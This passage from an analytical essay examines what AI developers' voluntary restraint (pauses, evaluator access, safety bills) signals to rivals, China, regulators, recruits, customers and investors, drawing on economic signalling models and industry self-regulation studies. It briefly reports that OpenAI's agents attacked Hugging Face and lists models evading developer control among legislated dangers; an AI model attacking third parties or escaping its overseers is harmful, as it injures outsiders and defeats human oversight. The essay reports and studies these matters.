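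In the clearest case of imitation, Altman said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to give outside evaluators access (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*). He named the commitment he was copying, and no incident had forced OpenAI to take that particular measure. Giving access was also far less expensive than stopping work.

There would be similar evidence for pauses if a developer adopted a distinctive measure soon after a rival did, without having had an incident of its own. Anthropic has said that it will experiment with a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on improving later ones. If OpenAI introduced the same wait and no law required it, an outside event affecting both companies would be an unlikely explanation.

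Amodei hopes for this kind of imitation and thinks it works best when the company setting the example is in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that a company that races to stay in the lead also encourages its rivals to race. They can copy Anthropic's evaluators and still respond to its next model by speeding up. Competitors might do better to agree on a slowdown directly than to interpret one another's pauses. According to Constantin, Amodei has asked for a US antitrust waiver that would let them make such an agreement.

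### Pausing as a message to China

Some advocates of a pause see the Chinese government as its audience. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that the best course is to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to "signal seriousness to China". The pause would allow time for a serious attempt to negotiate an international slowdown. If China proved determined to race regardless, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

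Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, thinks it will take many years of slower development to make the risk very small. The American lead is much shorter than that, so he thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary. Fudenberg and Koh say their model may also apply to competition between the United States and China. If Beijing thinks Washington would never stop, it has no reason to stop itself, and a costly American pause might change its mind.

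Amodei opposes a full pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. In a passage that StanislavKrym reproduces, he estimates that American companies rarely lead Chinese models by more than 6 to 12 months. A six-month pause could use up most or all of that lead. He supports international coordination on safety but wants to keep the export controls that limit China's access to advanced chips. Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

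If the American government slowed its own companies while denying chips to China, the chip restrictions might weaken the signal of caution. Some Chinese officials would see caution, but others could see a leader protecting its position. The model in *Demonstrating Restraint*, discussed earlier, gives them a reason for suspicion, because an aggressive state would be willing to sacrifice at least as much as a restrained one to prevent an attack while it was still vulnerable.

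Some Chinese observers already read American restraint as strategy. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai describes Anthropic's June proposal for a coordinated pause as part of a broader effort that also includes defense work, cybersecurity and lobbying. It notes that the proposed pause depended on several countries acting together under verification, so the United States and China would both have to take part. A developer that makes a conditional offer gives up little unless the other side accepts. A unilateral pause would be more convincing, and 凤凰网 described Anthropic's November delay as clearly expensive for the company. But 凤凰网 is a technology website, and its reaction is poor evidence of how officials in Beijing see the delay.

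The delay was also small by Lifland's standard. In his group's model, postponing one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continues delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The 14-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. If Chinese analysts make similar estimates, they will see that one American company has made a modest sacrifice, but learn very little about whether the United States would stop.

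## What regulators learn from voluntary restraint

American officials watch the same pauses as officials in Beijing, but they have to decide whether to pass a law. Economists who study pollution have two opposed explanations of why a company might do more than the law requires while lawmakers decide. It may hope to prevent a stricter law or to bring one about. Innes and Sam (2008) list both among the possible motives for voluntary pollution cuts, along with avoiding lawsuits, boycotts and frequent inspections.

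### Acting first to avoid a law

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) model an industry whose consumers would benefit from stricter regulation. Political campaigns are expensive, so consumers start one only if they expect to gain more from a law than the campaign costs. Firms can prevent a campaign by restraining themselves enough beforehand that a law would add too little to justify the expense.

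In an AI version, suppose a law would make developers test each model for 10 weeks, each week of testing would be worth $6 million to the public, and a campaign for the law would cost $24 million and be sure to succeed. If developers do no testing, the public gains 60 − 24 = $36 million by campaigning. If developers volunteer v weeks, a law adds only the other 10 − v, so the public doesn't campaign if

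6(10 − v) ≤ 24, or v ≥ 6.

Developers therefore volunteer exactly 6 weeks. At the weekly costs used earlier, this costs the careful developer $24 million instead of $40 million, and the careless one $60 million instead of $100 million. Both prefer this to the law, so a regulator can't tell from 6 weeks of testing which developer is careful.

The amount of restraint depends on how easily the public could get a law passed. If the campaign cost $12 million, developers would have to volunteer 8 weeks, and if it cost $60 million, they would volunteer none. Maxwell and colleagues found a similar pattern in data on toxic chemicals. A greater threat of regulation, measured by growing membership of conservation groups, led firms to release less.

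In the example, the public ends up with $36 million whether it campaigns or accepts the voluntary testing. This result assumes the testing continues after the campaigners lose interest. A factory that has installed cleaner equipment will probably keep using it, but an AI developer can drop a test before its next release.

### Exceeding the rules to invite stricter ones

Denicolò (2008), in *A signaling model of environmental overcompliance*, wanted to explain why some companies that exceed the rules also ask for tougher ones. His model has two firms and a government that wants to maximize social welfare. A cleaner technology would raise both firms' costs, but firm 1 can use it more cheaply than firm 2. Both firms know whether the technology is cheap or expensive overall, and the government doesn't. The game then runs as follows:

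1. Firm 1 decides whether to adopt the clean technology, although no law requires it. Firm 2 has nothing to gain from doing so and stays with the dirty one.
2. The government sees what firm 1 did, revises its estimate of the cost, and decides whether to require the clean technology.
3. The firms compete again, under the law if there is one.

Denicolò shows that firm 1 will exceed the rules only under three assumptions. First, the firm must profit from the law even when the technology is expensive, because the law hurts its competitor more. Otherwise it could tell the government the truth and be believed. Second, the law must be worth having only if the technology is cheap. Third, the government must start out too pessimistic about the technology's cost to pass the law without further evidence.

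In one of his examples, firm 1 begins as a monopolist, and a competitor will enter the market later unless a law makes entry unprofitable. Scaled to millions of dollars, firm 1 earns 250 a year with the dirty technology. With the clean one it earns 191 if the technology is cheap and about 141 if it is expensive. Sharing an unregulated market with the competitor would leave it with 111. Adopting the clean technology a year early therefore costs firm 1 $59 million or $109 million, and each later year under the law is worth $80 million or $29.5 million to it. It goes first if

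years under the law × yearly gain from the law > profit given up beforehand.

If the law will last two years, a firm with cheap clean technology gains about $100 million overall by adopting it before the law passes, while a firm with expensive technology would lose about $50 million. Only the first kind of firm adopts early, so the government can safely legislate when it sees the clean technology in use. This holds for any law lasting between about nine months and 3.7 years. For a shorter law, neither kind of firm would adopt early.

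A law that lasts five years is valuable enough to tempt a firm with expensive technology too. Suppose the government initially sees a 30 percent chance that the technology is cheap, and will legislate only at 50 percent or more. In one equilibrium, a firm with expensive technology copies the other 43 percent of the time, which is just enough to leave the government undecided. The government then legislates about three times in four when it sees the clean technology, and half of the laws it passes are mistakes. (In another equilibrium, no firm goes first and the government never legislates.)

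In this model, the government learns the cost of compliance from the signal, even though Firm 1 doesn't care about pollution. An AI regulator could likewise learn that a safeguard is affordable from a developer that adopted it only to burden its competitors. OpenAI's estimate that monitoring uses a fifth as much computing power as the work it covers would be useful to anyone drafting a monitoring rule, whatever OpenAI's reasons for publishing it.

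Denicolò gives two examples. The oil company Arco developed a cleaner gasoline in the 1980s and then supported strict Californian fuel standards that its trade association opposed. The industry became more concentrated after the standards took effect. In the mid-1980s, the chemical company DuPont broke with other producers of chlorofluorocarbons, gases that damage the ozone layer, and lobbied for tighter limits. It held patents on the substitutes and gained considerable market power. But when a stricter law follows a company's voluntary action, the company didn't necessarily want that law. Denicolò points out that the company may have tried to prevent regulation and failed, or may have made the law milder than it would have been.

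### What the models predict for an AI developer

| | A developer trying to prevent a law | A developer trying to bring one about |
|---|---|---|
| Who shows restraint | Companies that expect regulation, often acting together | The company that can comply most cheaply, often acting alone |
| What it tells lawmakers | Voluntary measures are enough | The measures work and everyone should have to take them |
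| Its preferred outcome | No new law, or a mild one | A law that costs its competitors more |
| What a regulator learns | The company takes the threat of a law seriously | The measure is affordable, at least for that company |

A developer that cares about safety would mostly resemble the one in the right-hand column, because its competitors' models are dangerous too and only a law can restrain all of them. The two would differ most clearly over a rule that cost them more than their competitors. Denicolò's firm 1 would oppose such a rule, while the developer that cares about safety might support it.

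### Voluntary programs in older industries

The American chemical industry started its Responsible Care program in October 1989. Public confidence in the industry had been falling, especially after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands. The Chemical Manufacturers Association required all its members to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes did not specify how much pollution a company should cut. Companies assessed their own progress with no required outside review, and the association expelled none of them for falling short.

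In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox compared members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary program, with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. They used the toxic emissions that 3,606 facilities at about 1,500 firms had to report to the federal government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each facility with others of its size and line of business. Companies that were dirtier than their peers were more likely to be members, and members then improved more slowly than non-members.

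The difference in improvement between Responsible Care members and nonmembers was no longer significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so the program may not have made its members worse. Members may also have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully. But King and Lenox found no sign that the program helped. Toxicity-weighted emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the period, and a regulator looking only at that total might have credited Responsible Care.

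King and Lenox describe how such a program can act as a "smoke screen". Without it, companies would have responded to public pressure in different ways, which would have helped outsiders tell them apart. Membership made them look alike. King and Lenox contrast this with the nuclear power industry's own safety institute, which twice gave the federal regulator its assessment of a member. In one case, the regulator ordered a shutdown. King later argued in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that effective programs depend on impartial checks of whether members comply, and on pressure from activists or the threat of regulation.

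The Climate Challenge program, which ran from 1995 to 2000, allows a comparison of early and late joiners. Electric utilities agreed with the US Department of Energy to limit their greenhouse gas emissions, and both sides said openly that success might make regulation unnecessary. Each company set its own target and could leave without penalty. *Voluntary Agreements to Improve Environmental Quality* (Delmas and Montes-Sancho, 2009) covers 132 large utilities, of which 62 joined at a public ceremony in March 1995, 21 joined later and 49 stayed out.

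Delmas and Montes-Sancho estimated how likely each utility was to join early, late or not at all, then tested whether those probabilities predicted its carbon dioxide emissions per unit of electricity. This method corrects in part for companies choosing whether to join. Early joiners reduced their emissions more than non-participants did, but late joiners did not. Across all participants, the program had no significant effect. The size of the early joiners' reduction is unclear, because the paper gives it as 14.1 percent but also describes a fall from 0.69 to 0.204 tons per megawatt-hour, which would be 70 percent.

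The early joiners faced more political pressure and were more prominent in their states, as the forestalling model predicts. They had also spent more on pollution controls before the program began. Late joiners had spent less than even the utilities that never joined, so joining late suggested weak past efforts. One reason to join late was to avoid standing out. Nine months after the ceremony, a nonprofit put Virginia Power on a list of the country's worst polluters, partly because it had not joined.

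The same pattern appeared among AI companies, where the first signatories of the White House commitments later scored higher than the second group. But regulators could measure emissions in both older industries, and nobody has a comparable measure of how dangerous an AI developer's work is. King and Lenox used routine emissions partly because accidents were too rare to judge a company by, and rare accidents are the main worry with AI. Most utilities of the 1990s also had little competition for household customers, so they lost less by being careful. AI is easier to regulate than chemicals in one respect, because the leading developers are few enough for a regulator to examine each one, as in nuclear power.

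### Restraint paired with calls for regulation

In June 2026, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed that the United States regulate advanced AI the way it regulates aircraft. Qualified outsiders would have to test models above a certain computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would put substantial money behind its policy proposals as a first step to "signal our seriousness".

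Endorsing a law costs a developer money only to the extent that the endorsement makes the law more likely to pass. If a law would cost the developer $500 million, an endorsement that raises its chance of passing by 1 percentage point costs $5 million on average, and one that raises it by 20 points costs $100 million. Calling for strict rules that Congress seems unlikely to pass is therefore close to cheap talk.

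Anthropic's support for state laws that did pass is better evidence. Amodei says the company backed SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois, all of which require developers to disclose safety information. But Anthropic had published a safety framework in 2023, so these laws required little that it wasn't already doing. The sequence fits Denicolò's model, since one company showed that a framework was affordable and lawmakers then required one. The model fits less well on competitors' costs, because many competitors had published frameworks too.

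In November, Amodei presented Anthropic's own measures as a "demonstration of our belief" in the principles he wanted Congress to adopt, but at least one measure fell short of them. Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that Anthropic waits 14 days before using a new model in its research, far less than the 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants the law to require. In Denicolò's model, firm 1 convinces the government by adopting the whole standard in advance. Anthropic can show that a two-week wait is bearable, but not that a two-month wait would be. One would expect this gap from any company, careful or careless, that fears losing ground by waiting alone.

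OpenAI has also combined restraint with attempts to shape the rules. Altman's talks with the White House about slowing down began before the company announced its first pause. A private warning earns no publicity, so a desire for attention is unlikely to explain it. It also gives officials time to ask questions and compare the answers with what the company does later. But a developer hoping to keep federal oversight voluntary would have good reason to keep officials informed.

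OpenAI's formal proposal looks more like an attempt to forestall regulation. An analysis by the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that the proposal set out preemption, under which federal law would override state laws, in far more detail than anything else. OpenAI left policymakers to work out much of how to measure risk, where to set the thresholds and who would do the assessments. A company would benefit from preemption as soon as it took effect, even if the federal safeguards took years to build.

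### The bill Anthropic circulated in Congress

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws.

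Anthropic said the draft represented the framework it had been advocating since June, but Amodei's comparison with aircraft had suggested something stricter. An aircraft maker has to show that a new model is safe before it carries passengers. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft would require the government to prove to a court that an AI model was dangerous. The grounds for blocking a model did not include automated research, one of Amodei's four dangers.

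Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress, and might make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. He also thought passing the draft could use up the opportunity for stronger regulation. This is close to what Maxwell and colleagues describe, except that the company would forestall a strict law with a weak one rather than with voluntary restraint.

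Anthropic may have drafted only what it thought Congress would pass, and a weak law can be better than none. Still, the draft probably reveals more about the company's priorities than its essays do. Anthropic wrote it for the people who could enact it, in the detail that determines what a law costs, and didn't expect the public to see it. After the criticism, Anthropic said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite it. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, describes the approach that followed in November as a federal floor rather than a ceiling, which would leave states free to go further. By then Democrats had won control of Congress. Anthropic may have listened to its critics, or it may have offered more because a strict law had become more likely.

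### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gets the government to write or apply rules for the industry's benefit instead of the public's. Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of this because it supports regulation. Some critics fear that strict rules will shut out small competitors, as the law does in Denicolò's example of the monopolist. Others, like Hashim, fear that the rules will be too weak to restrain large companies. A law that required a lot of paperwork but little caution could both shut out small competitors and fail to restrain large ones.

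In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the industry regulate itself, however sincere Amodei may be. He points out that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A leading company can gain from a slowdown that preserves its lead.

Amodei responds to the charge about small competitors by saying that Anthropic has tried to exempt companies unlikely to build the most advanced models. Lawfare reports that he cites SB 53 and the RAISE Act, whose provisions apply only to companies with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Startups dispute that such exemptions spare them the burden of compliance. Large competitors with weak safety programs would not be exempt, and they would have to spend more than Anthropic to catch up. That could benefit Anthropic, but a regulator would want careless companies to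 bear most of the cost.

The 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei proposes is harder to interpret. It might hurt the leading company most, since its new models are presumably the most useful for research. But it would also stop a competitor from using a breakthrough to overtake the leader quickly. Until someone estimates which effect is larger, Anthropic's support for the rule is consistent with both concern for safety and a wish to stay ahead.

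A regulator can use a company's evidence without adopting the bill the company wants. In Denicolò's model, the government learns from what firm 1 does, then decides for itself whether a law is worthwhile. An AI regulator could similarly study how much Anthropic's or OpenAI's safeguards cost to run, while leaving the thresholds and the choice of evaluators to people who don't work for either company. The mistaken laws in the five-year example are a reason for officials to check those costs, because a company that expects to gain enough from a law may adopt an expensive safeguard to make it look cheap.

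### When the law requires the gesture

A company that does what the law requires reveals less about itself than one that does the same thing voluntarily. SB 53 has required large developers in California to publish safety frameworks since January 2026. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), New York will require them from January 2027, when a similar law takes effect in Illinois.

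In the earlier example, careful companies were much more likely than careless ones to publish a framework, so publishing raised an observer's confidence that a company was careful from 70 to 81 percent. Suppose that under the new laws 99 percent of careful companies and 95 percent of careless ones publish. Publishing would then raise the observer's confidence only to 71 percent. Not publishing would lower it to 32 percent, as before, but hardly any company would fail to publish.

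The content of a framework can still be informative. California also requires developers to follow the frameworks they publish, so a precise promise exposes a company to more legal risk than a vague one. A developer that writes "we will pause" where the law would have allowed "we may consider pausing" gives up some freedom. But the fines are too small to make this a large sacrifice. New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million, which Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Bad publicity would probably cost a company more.

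A requirement to test models can also remove the best opportunities for developers to signal caution. In the earlier example where testing finds nothing more after 4 weeks, a law requiring those 4 weeks would leave developers only idle delay to volunteer, which burdens careful and careless ones equally. Both would wait up to 5 more weeks for the regulator's trust, so the regulator couldn't tell them apart by how long they wait. The regulator gets useful testing from every developer, which is worth more to it than knowing which of them would have volunteered. But a careful developer that wants to stand out has to do something else, such as protecting its models from theft better than the law requires.

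Outside checks will also become weaker signals of caution as laws require them. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the Illinois law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Admitting an auditor will then be little evidence of a company's caution, though giving embedded evaluators wider access than an audit needs could still be a signal. Amodei wants Congress to require embedded evaluators as well. If it does, Anthropic will lose one of the practices that now set it apart. A company that only wanted to look more careful than its competitors would have reason to oppose such a requirement. But Denicolò's firm 1 would welcome it if it cost competitors more.

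## What recruits, customers and investors learn from restraint

A regulator has little reason to reward a developer for a safeguard that the law requires of everyone, but researchers choosing an employer can reward restraint that goes beyond the law. They can accept less pay from a developer they trust, or work harder for it. Once they join, they see the company from the inside, so they can check their judgment in a way that most regulators can't.

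Suppose 100 safety-minded researchers will each accept $200,000 a year less from a developer they believe is careful. That saves the developer $20 million a year, or $80 million if the researchers stay for four years. A careless developer that wins their trust saves money only until they find out and leave. It then spends $100,000 to replace each of them, or $10 million in total. The table uses the weekly costs of delay from the earlier example, $4 million for the careful developer and $10 million for the careless one.

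| Time staff take to find out | Careless developer's gain from their trust | Longest delay it would copy | Careful developer's cost of standing out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Nothing | None | Nothing |
| 1 year | $10 million | 1 week | $4 million |
| 2 years | $30 million | 3 weeks | $12 million |
| They never do | $80 million | 8 weeks | $32 million |

The careful developer would wait up to 20 weeks in every case, so a delay can always distinguish it from a careless one. The sooner staff find out which kind of developer they work for, the shorter the delay needs to be. If they find out within six months, a careless developer gains nothing by deceiving them, so even an unsupported claim to be careful would be credible.

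A careless developer has more reason to imitate a careful one if it wants the recruits for other work. Suppose it moves them from safety research to products, and each recruit earns the developer an extra $2 million before leaving after a year. Its gain rises from $10 million to $210 million, so it would copy a delay of up to 21 weeks, longer than the careful developer would accept. Staff who discover that their employer is careless may also be slow to leave, either because they are waiting to receive all their shares or because they think they can do more good by staying.

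### Experiments with job seekers

In *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, Burbano (2016) tested whether people accept less pay from an employer that seems socially responsible. Her first experiment took place on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for a few cents. She posed as a company that needed workers to interpret an image, and told a random selection about the company's charitable giving. Each of the 434 workers in the final sample stated the lowest pay, up to 30 cents, that they would accept for a one-minute task. A random draw then set the wage, so nobody could gain by exaggerating.

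Workers who read about the charitable giving asked for 14.0 cents on average, about 11 percent less than the 15.8 cents the others asked for. This difference was only marginally significant. The response was much stronger among workers with perfect approval ratings. They normally asked for about 7 cents more than other workers, but gave up most of that premium after reading about the giving.

In the second experiment, a real start-up advertised data-entry jobs on Elance, a marketplace for freelancers, and 79 applicants bid. Those who read that the company wanted to benefit the community and the environment bid $73 on average, 44 percent less than the others' average of $131. The gap shrank to about $30 when Burbano excluded the most extreme bids and adjusted for the applicants' characteristics. The message also mentioned excellent service, so the company's social goals may not account for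 the whole effect.

The start-up gave no evidence of its good intentions, and the charitable company on Mechanical Turk did not exist. Unsupported claims evidently influenced people who had only a few minutes to decide and little opportunity to check them.

The workers may also have had selfish reasons to respond. Nearly half of those on Mechanical Turk who read about the giving agreed that it was a sign of a trustworthy employer, and they asked for about 3 cents less than those who did not agree. Burbano suggests that they expected a generous company to treat its workers fairly. An AI researcher might similarly take a safety pause as a sign of good management and reward it without caring much about safety. *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good* (Burbano, 2019) describes a later experiment in which a message about charitable giving also made gig workers more willing to do extra work,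 especially the most public-spirited ones.

For *Toward an Understanding of Corporate Social Responsibility* (2019), Hedblom, Hickman and List set up a data-entry company and advertised jobs in 12 American cities. The 1,103 people who asked for details received an email offering either $11 or $15 an hour. In about half of the emails, the company also said, truthfully, that some of its clients were charities and that it charged them only what the work cost.

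| Share of people who applied | $11 an hour | $15 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary email | 30.1% | 40.8% |
| Email that mentioned charitable clients | 38.2% | 49.4% |

Mentioning the charities raised applications by about 24 percent overall, three-quarters of the increase from offering $4 an hour more. The company then hired 170 people, who recorded details of street photographs for up to ten days. The economists estimate that those who had read about the charities before applying took about 15 percent less time per photograph and were slightly more accurate. Every worker also had some days when the client was identified on screen as a charity. On those days they took 24 percent less time per photograph, with almost no loss of accuracy.

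These gains are large enough to attract an employer that cares only about money. Hedblom and colleagues estimate that a company with at least 411 such workers could spend $1 million a year on social responsibility and recover it all through better recruits. If careless companies can make the same profit, the spending isn't evidence of good intentions. The spending may also have drawbacks, since List and Momeni found in an earlier experiment that social responsibility led some employees to misbehave.

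### How far AI researchers resemble these workers

A researcher joining a leading AI company is choosing a job that may last for years, and she often knows people who already work there, so an unsupported promise should persuade her less than it persuaded Burbano's freelancers. But she can probably afford to give up a larger share of her pay than a data-entry worker can. Safety also has much more to do with her daily work than a charity donation has to do with interpreting an image. The best workers on Mechanical Turk responded strongly, which suggests that talented people may care more about such things, though a perfect rating for one-minute tasks is very different from a record of AI research.

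Restraint may also put off some recruits. Someone who wants to train the most capable model could see a six-week delay as a reason to go elsewhere. None of the experiments included a sacrifice that made the job itself less attractive.

The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that 80 percent of Anthropic's employees were still there after two years, compared with 67 percent at OpenAI. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. These figures are consistent with restraint helping a developer attract and keep staff, but they don't show why anyone moved or stayed. Pay, the prospect of valuable shares and admiration for Anthropic's products could all have contributed. The figures also predate the company's decision to drop its promise to pause, so they can't show whether that decision led any staff to leave.

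Surveys show that many researchers worry about AI, but an employer can't infer from that how much pay they would give up. In a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance of human extinction or something similarly severe at 5 percent. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, cites that figure and reports that more than 1,300 employees eventually signed the July petition for tools to slow AI development. People can sign a petition without leaving their jobs, so their signatures are weak evidence that they would choose an employer for its caution.

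### Amodei's account of recruiting

In his November essay, Amodei claims that recruits can spread good practices from one company to another. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because it was known for "some responsible or positive practice X". When they accept, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. He says that those companies "almost without fail" become much more interested in X once a few candidates do so. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

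Amodei does not name the practices or the companies, so outsiders cannot check whether the rivals changed their behavior or only showed interest. Any that did change may have had other reasons, such as a new law or an accident of their own.

Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates might praise X to get the job, since they have to show that they fit Anthropic's culture. If 20 percent of recruits choose Anthropic because of X but 80 percent say they did, a rival that believes them will overestimate X's importance to recruits fourfold. Amodei's request probably adds to the problem, because a recruit has little reason to refuse a future boss. Even so, Mowshowitz thinks the effects are usually good, and an exaggerated account might still persuade a rival to adopt a useful safeguard.

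The rival has better evidence, because it knows what it offered each candidate. A researcher who turned down its offer of $2 million a year to earn $1.5 million at Anthropic gave up $500,000 a year for some other benefit. Before concluding that Anthropic's caution was the attraction, the rival would still have to rule out a better project or a hope that Anthropic's shares would rise faster.

### What staff see and why they leave

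Employees are a better-informed audience than the public, which learned largely from insiders that the Superalignment team was short of computing power. An employee who resigns in protest also gives up a well-paid job to make the criticism, which an outside critic does not have to do.

Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 over its treatment of safety research and soon joined Anthropic, the kind of move the hiring mechanism predicts. Jacob Coxon also went from OpenAI to Anthropic, but he left Anthropic in September 2026, after three years researching how to train models at the two companies. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote. In his view, OpenAI's staff had not really taken in what was at stake. He said Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

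Coxon thought Anthropic's people took the danger more seriously than OpenAI's did, but he did not think this made Anthropic willing to slow down enough. Outsiders tend to confuse concern with willingness to slow down, so they should be careful about using employees' worries to judge how much speed a developer will give up.

Two senior people who stayed at Anthropic publicly agreed with parts of what he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, said there was a more than 10 percent chance that AI kills everyone within a decade and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were more concerned. He said that AI companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

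Both men spoke while Anthropic was preparing to go public, when a company that cared only about its image would have wanted them to keep quiet. That they felt able to speak is modest evidence in the company's favor. But Anthropic has long said publicly that AI is dangerous, so their risk estimates were less awkward for it than an accusation of broken promises would have been.

Resignations are hard to compare across companies. The Associated Press's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (2026) notes that both Anthropic and OpenAI have had high-profile departures over safety. Suppose one company employs 1,000 safety-minded people and loses 10 in protest, while another employs 50 and loses 3. The first gets more bad publicity, but it has lost 1 percent of its safety-minded staff and the second has lost 6 percent. A company that hires nobody who cares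 about safety will have no such resignations.

Silence can also mislead outsiders, because an employee who leaves quietly may be unhappy with the company but stand to lose millions of dollars by criticizing it. In 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreements had threatened departing employees with the loss of their vested shares if they criticized the company. OpenAI then dropped the terms and said it had never enforced them.

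A resignation may affect other audiences most. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81*, a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, that public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon's post and grew further when the heads of AI companies called for a slowdown. Amodei published his first essay on pacing within days of Coxon's resignation. Even a careless chief executive would have had good reason to publish something similar that week, so the resignation makes the essay slightly weaker evidence of caution.

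### The November statement against Anthropic

On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was "not a safe AI company". According to The Next Web, the coalition accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker, as well as accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. The organizers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

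The complaints rested largely on public facts, such as Anthropic's February decision to drop its promise to pause, so outsiders learned less about the company's private behavior from the statement than they could from an employee. Most signers also risked little by signing. The coalition was broad enough that one faction's grudge is unlikely to explain all the complaints, but accelerationists and safety researchers may object to Anthropic for opposite reasons. The number of signatures can't show how many people think Anthropic is less careful than its competitors, because someone can think the company is unsafe without thinking its competitors are any safer.

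The statement does matter for hiring, because Anthropic's wage discount depends on people who share the signers' concerns. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that several prominent safety researchers had broken with the company in recent months. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters, and Coxon spoke to them. If half of the 100 researchers in the opening example stopped trusting Anthropic and asked for full pay, it would lose $10 million a year, a real but tiny penalty for a company with revenue of about $1.3 billion a week. It could lose far more if those researchers left.

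Anthropic announced its training delay twelve days after the statement. The criticism may have influenced the timing, but planning the transfer of more than 100 employees would take longer than that.

### Whether customers pay for safety

Business customers want models that don't embarrass them. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a single AI provider that supplies several competing companies, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice. Both the provider and the agencies can pay for extra safety training. Each agency then negotiates a fee with the provider, and the agencies compete for customers.

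Competition leads the agencies to spend more on safety than would maximize the industry's total profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from the others. The provider may spend too little, because its training makes the model safer for every agency but the provider recovers only part of the benefit through its fees.

Suppose, to simplify, that extra training costs the provider $6 million and saves ten customers $1 million each. If the provider can negotiate fees equal to half the savings, it earns $5 million and loses $1 million overall, so a provider interested only in profit won't do the training. A careful provider will if it values preventing the harm to other people at more than $1 million.

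The training is informative because customers don't pay for it in full. If the fees captured 70 percent of the savings, both kinds of provider would do it. Customers who pay well for safety can get safer models, but they make it harder for everyone else to tell which developers would have been careful anyway.

Tsoy's paper is theoretical and contains no data on what customers buy. It also leaves out catastrophic risks. Customers have even less reason to pay to reduce these, since most of the victims would never have bought the product. A travel agency might pay more for a chatbot that gives accurate advice, but it is unlikely to pay more for a delay that makes a future model harder to steal.

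Customers' behavior in 2026 gives little sign that they punish developers for safety failures. Two months after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI was turning away new ChatGPT Pro subscribers because of heavy demand for Astra. Some customers may have left or hesitated, but not enough to leave OpenAI with spare capacity. Others may have thought the extra safeguards made Astra a better product.

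### Anthropic's shares on November 30

Investors seemed to welcome Anthropic's decision to postpone its next training run by at least six weeks. Nolan reported that the shares opened about 7 percent higher that Monday, and they closed 15.86 percent higher, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). A Korean market report, 정's *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승* (2026), puts the increase in the company's value at $190 billion. By comparison, six weeks of Anthropic's entire revenue would be about $8 billion.

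A rise that large is hard to attribute to the delay alone, and the shares were already moving sharply:

- On November 19, they closed at just over $97 on their first day of trading, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*.
- The following week, they fell below the $83 at which Anthropic had sold them.
- On Friday, November 27, they rose 10.98 percent (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026)), before Anthropic had announced any delay.
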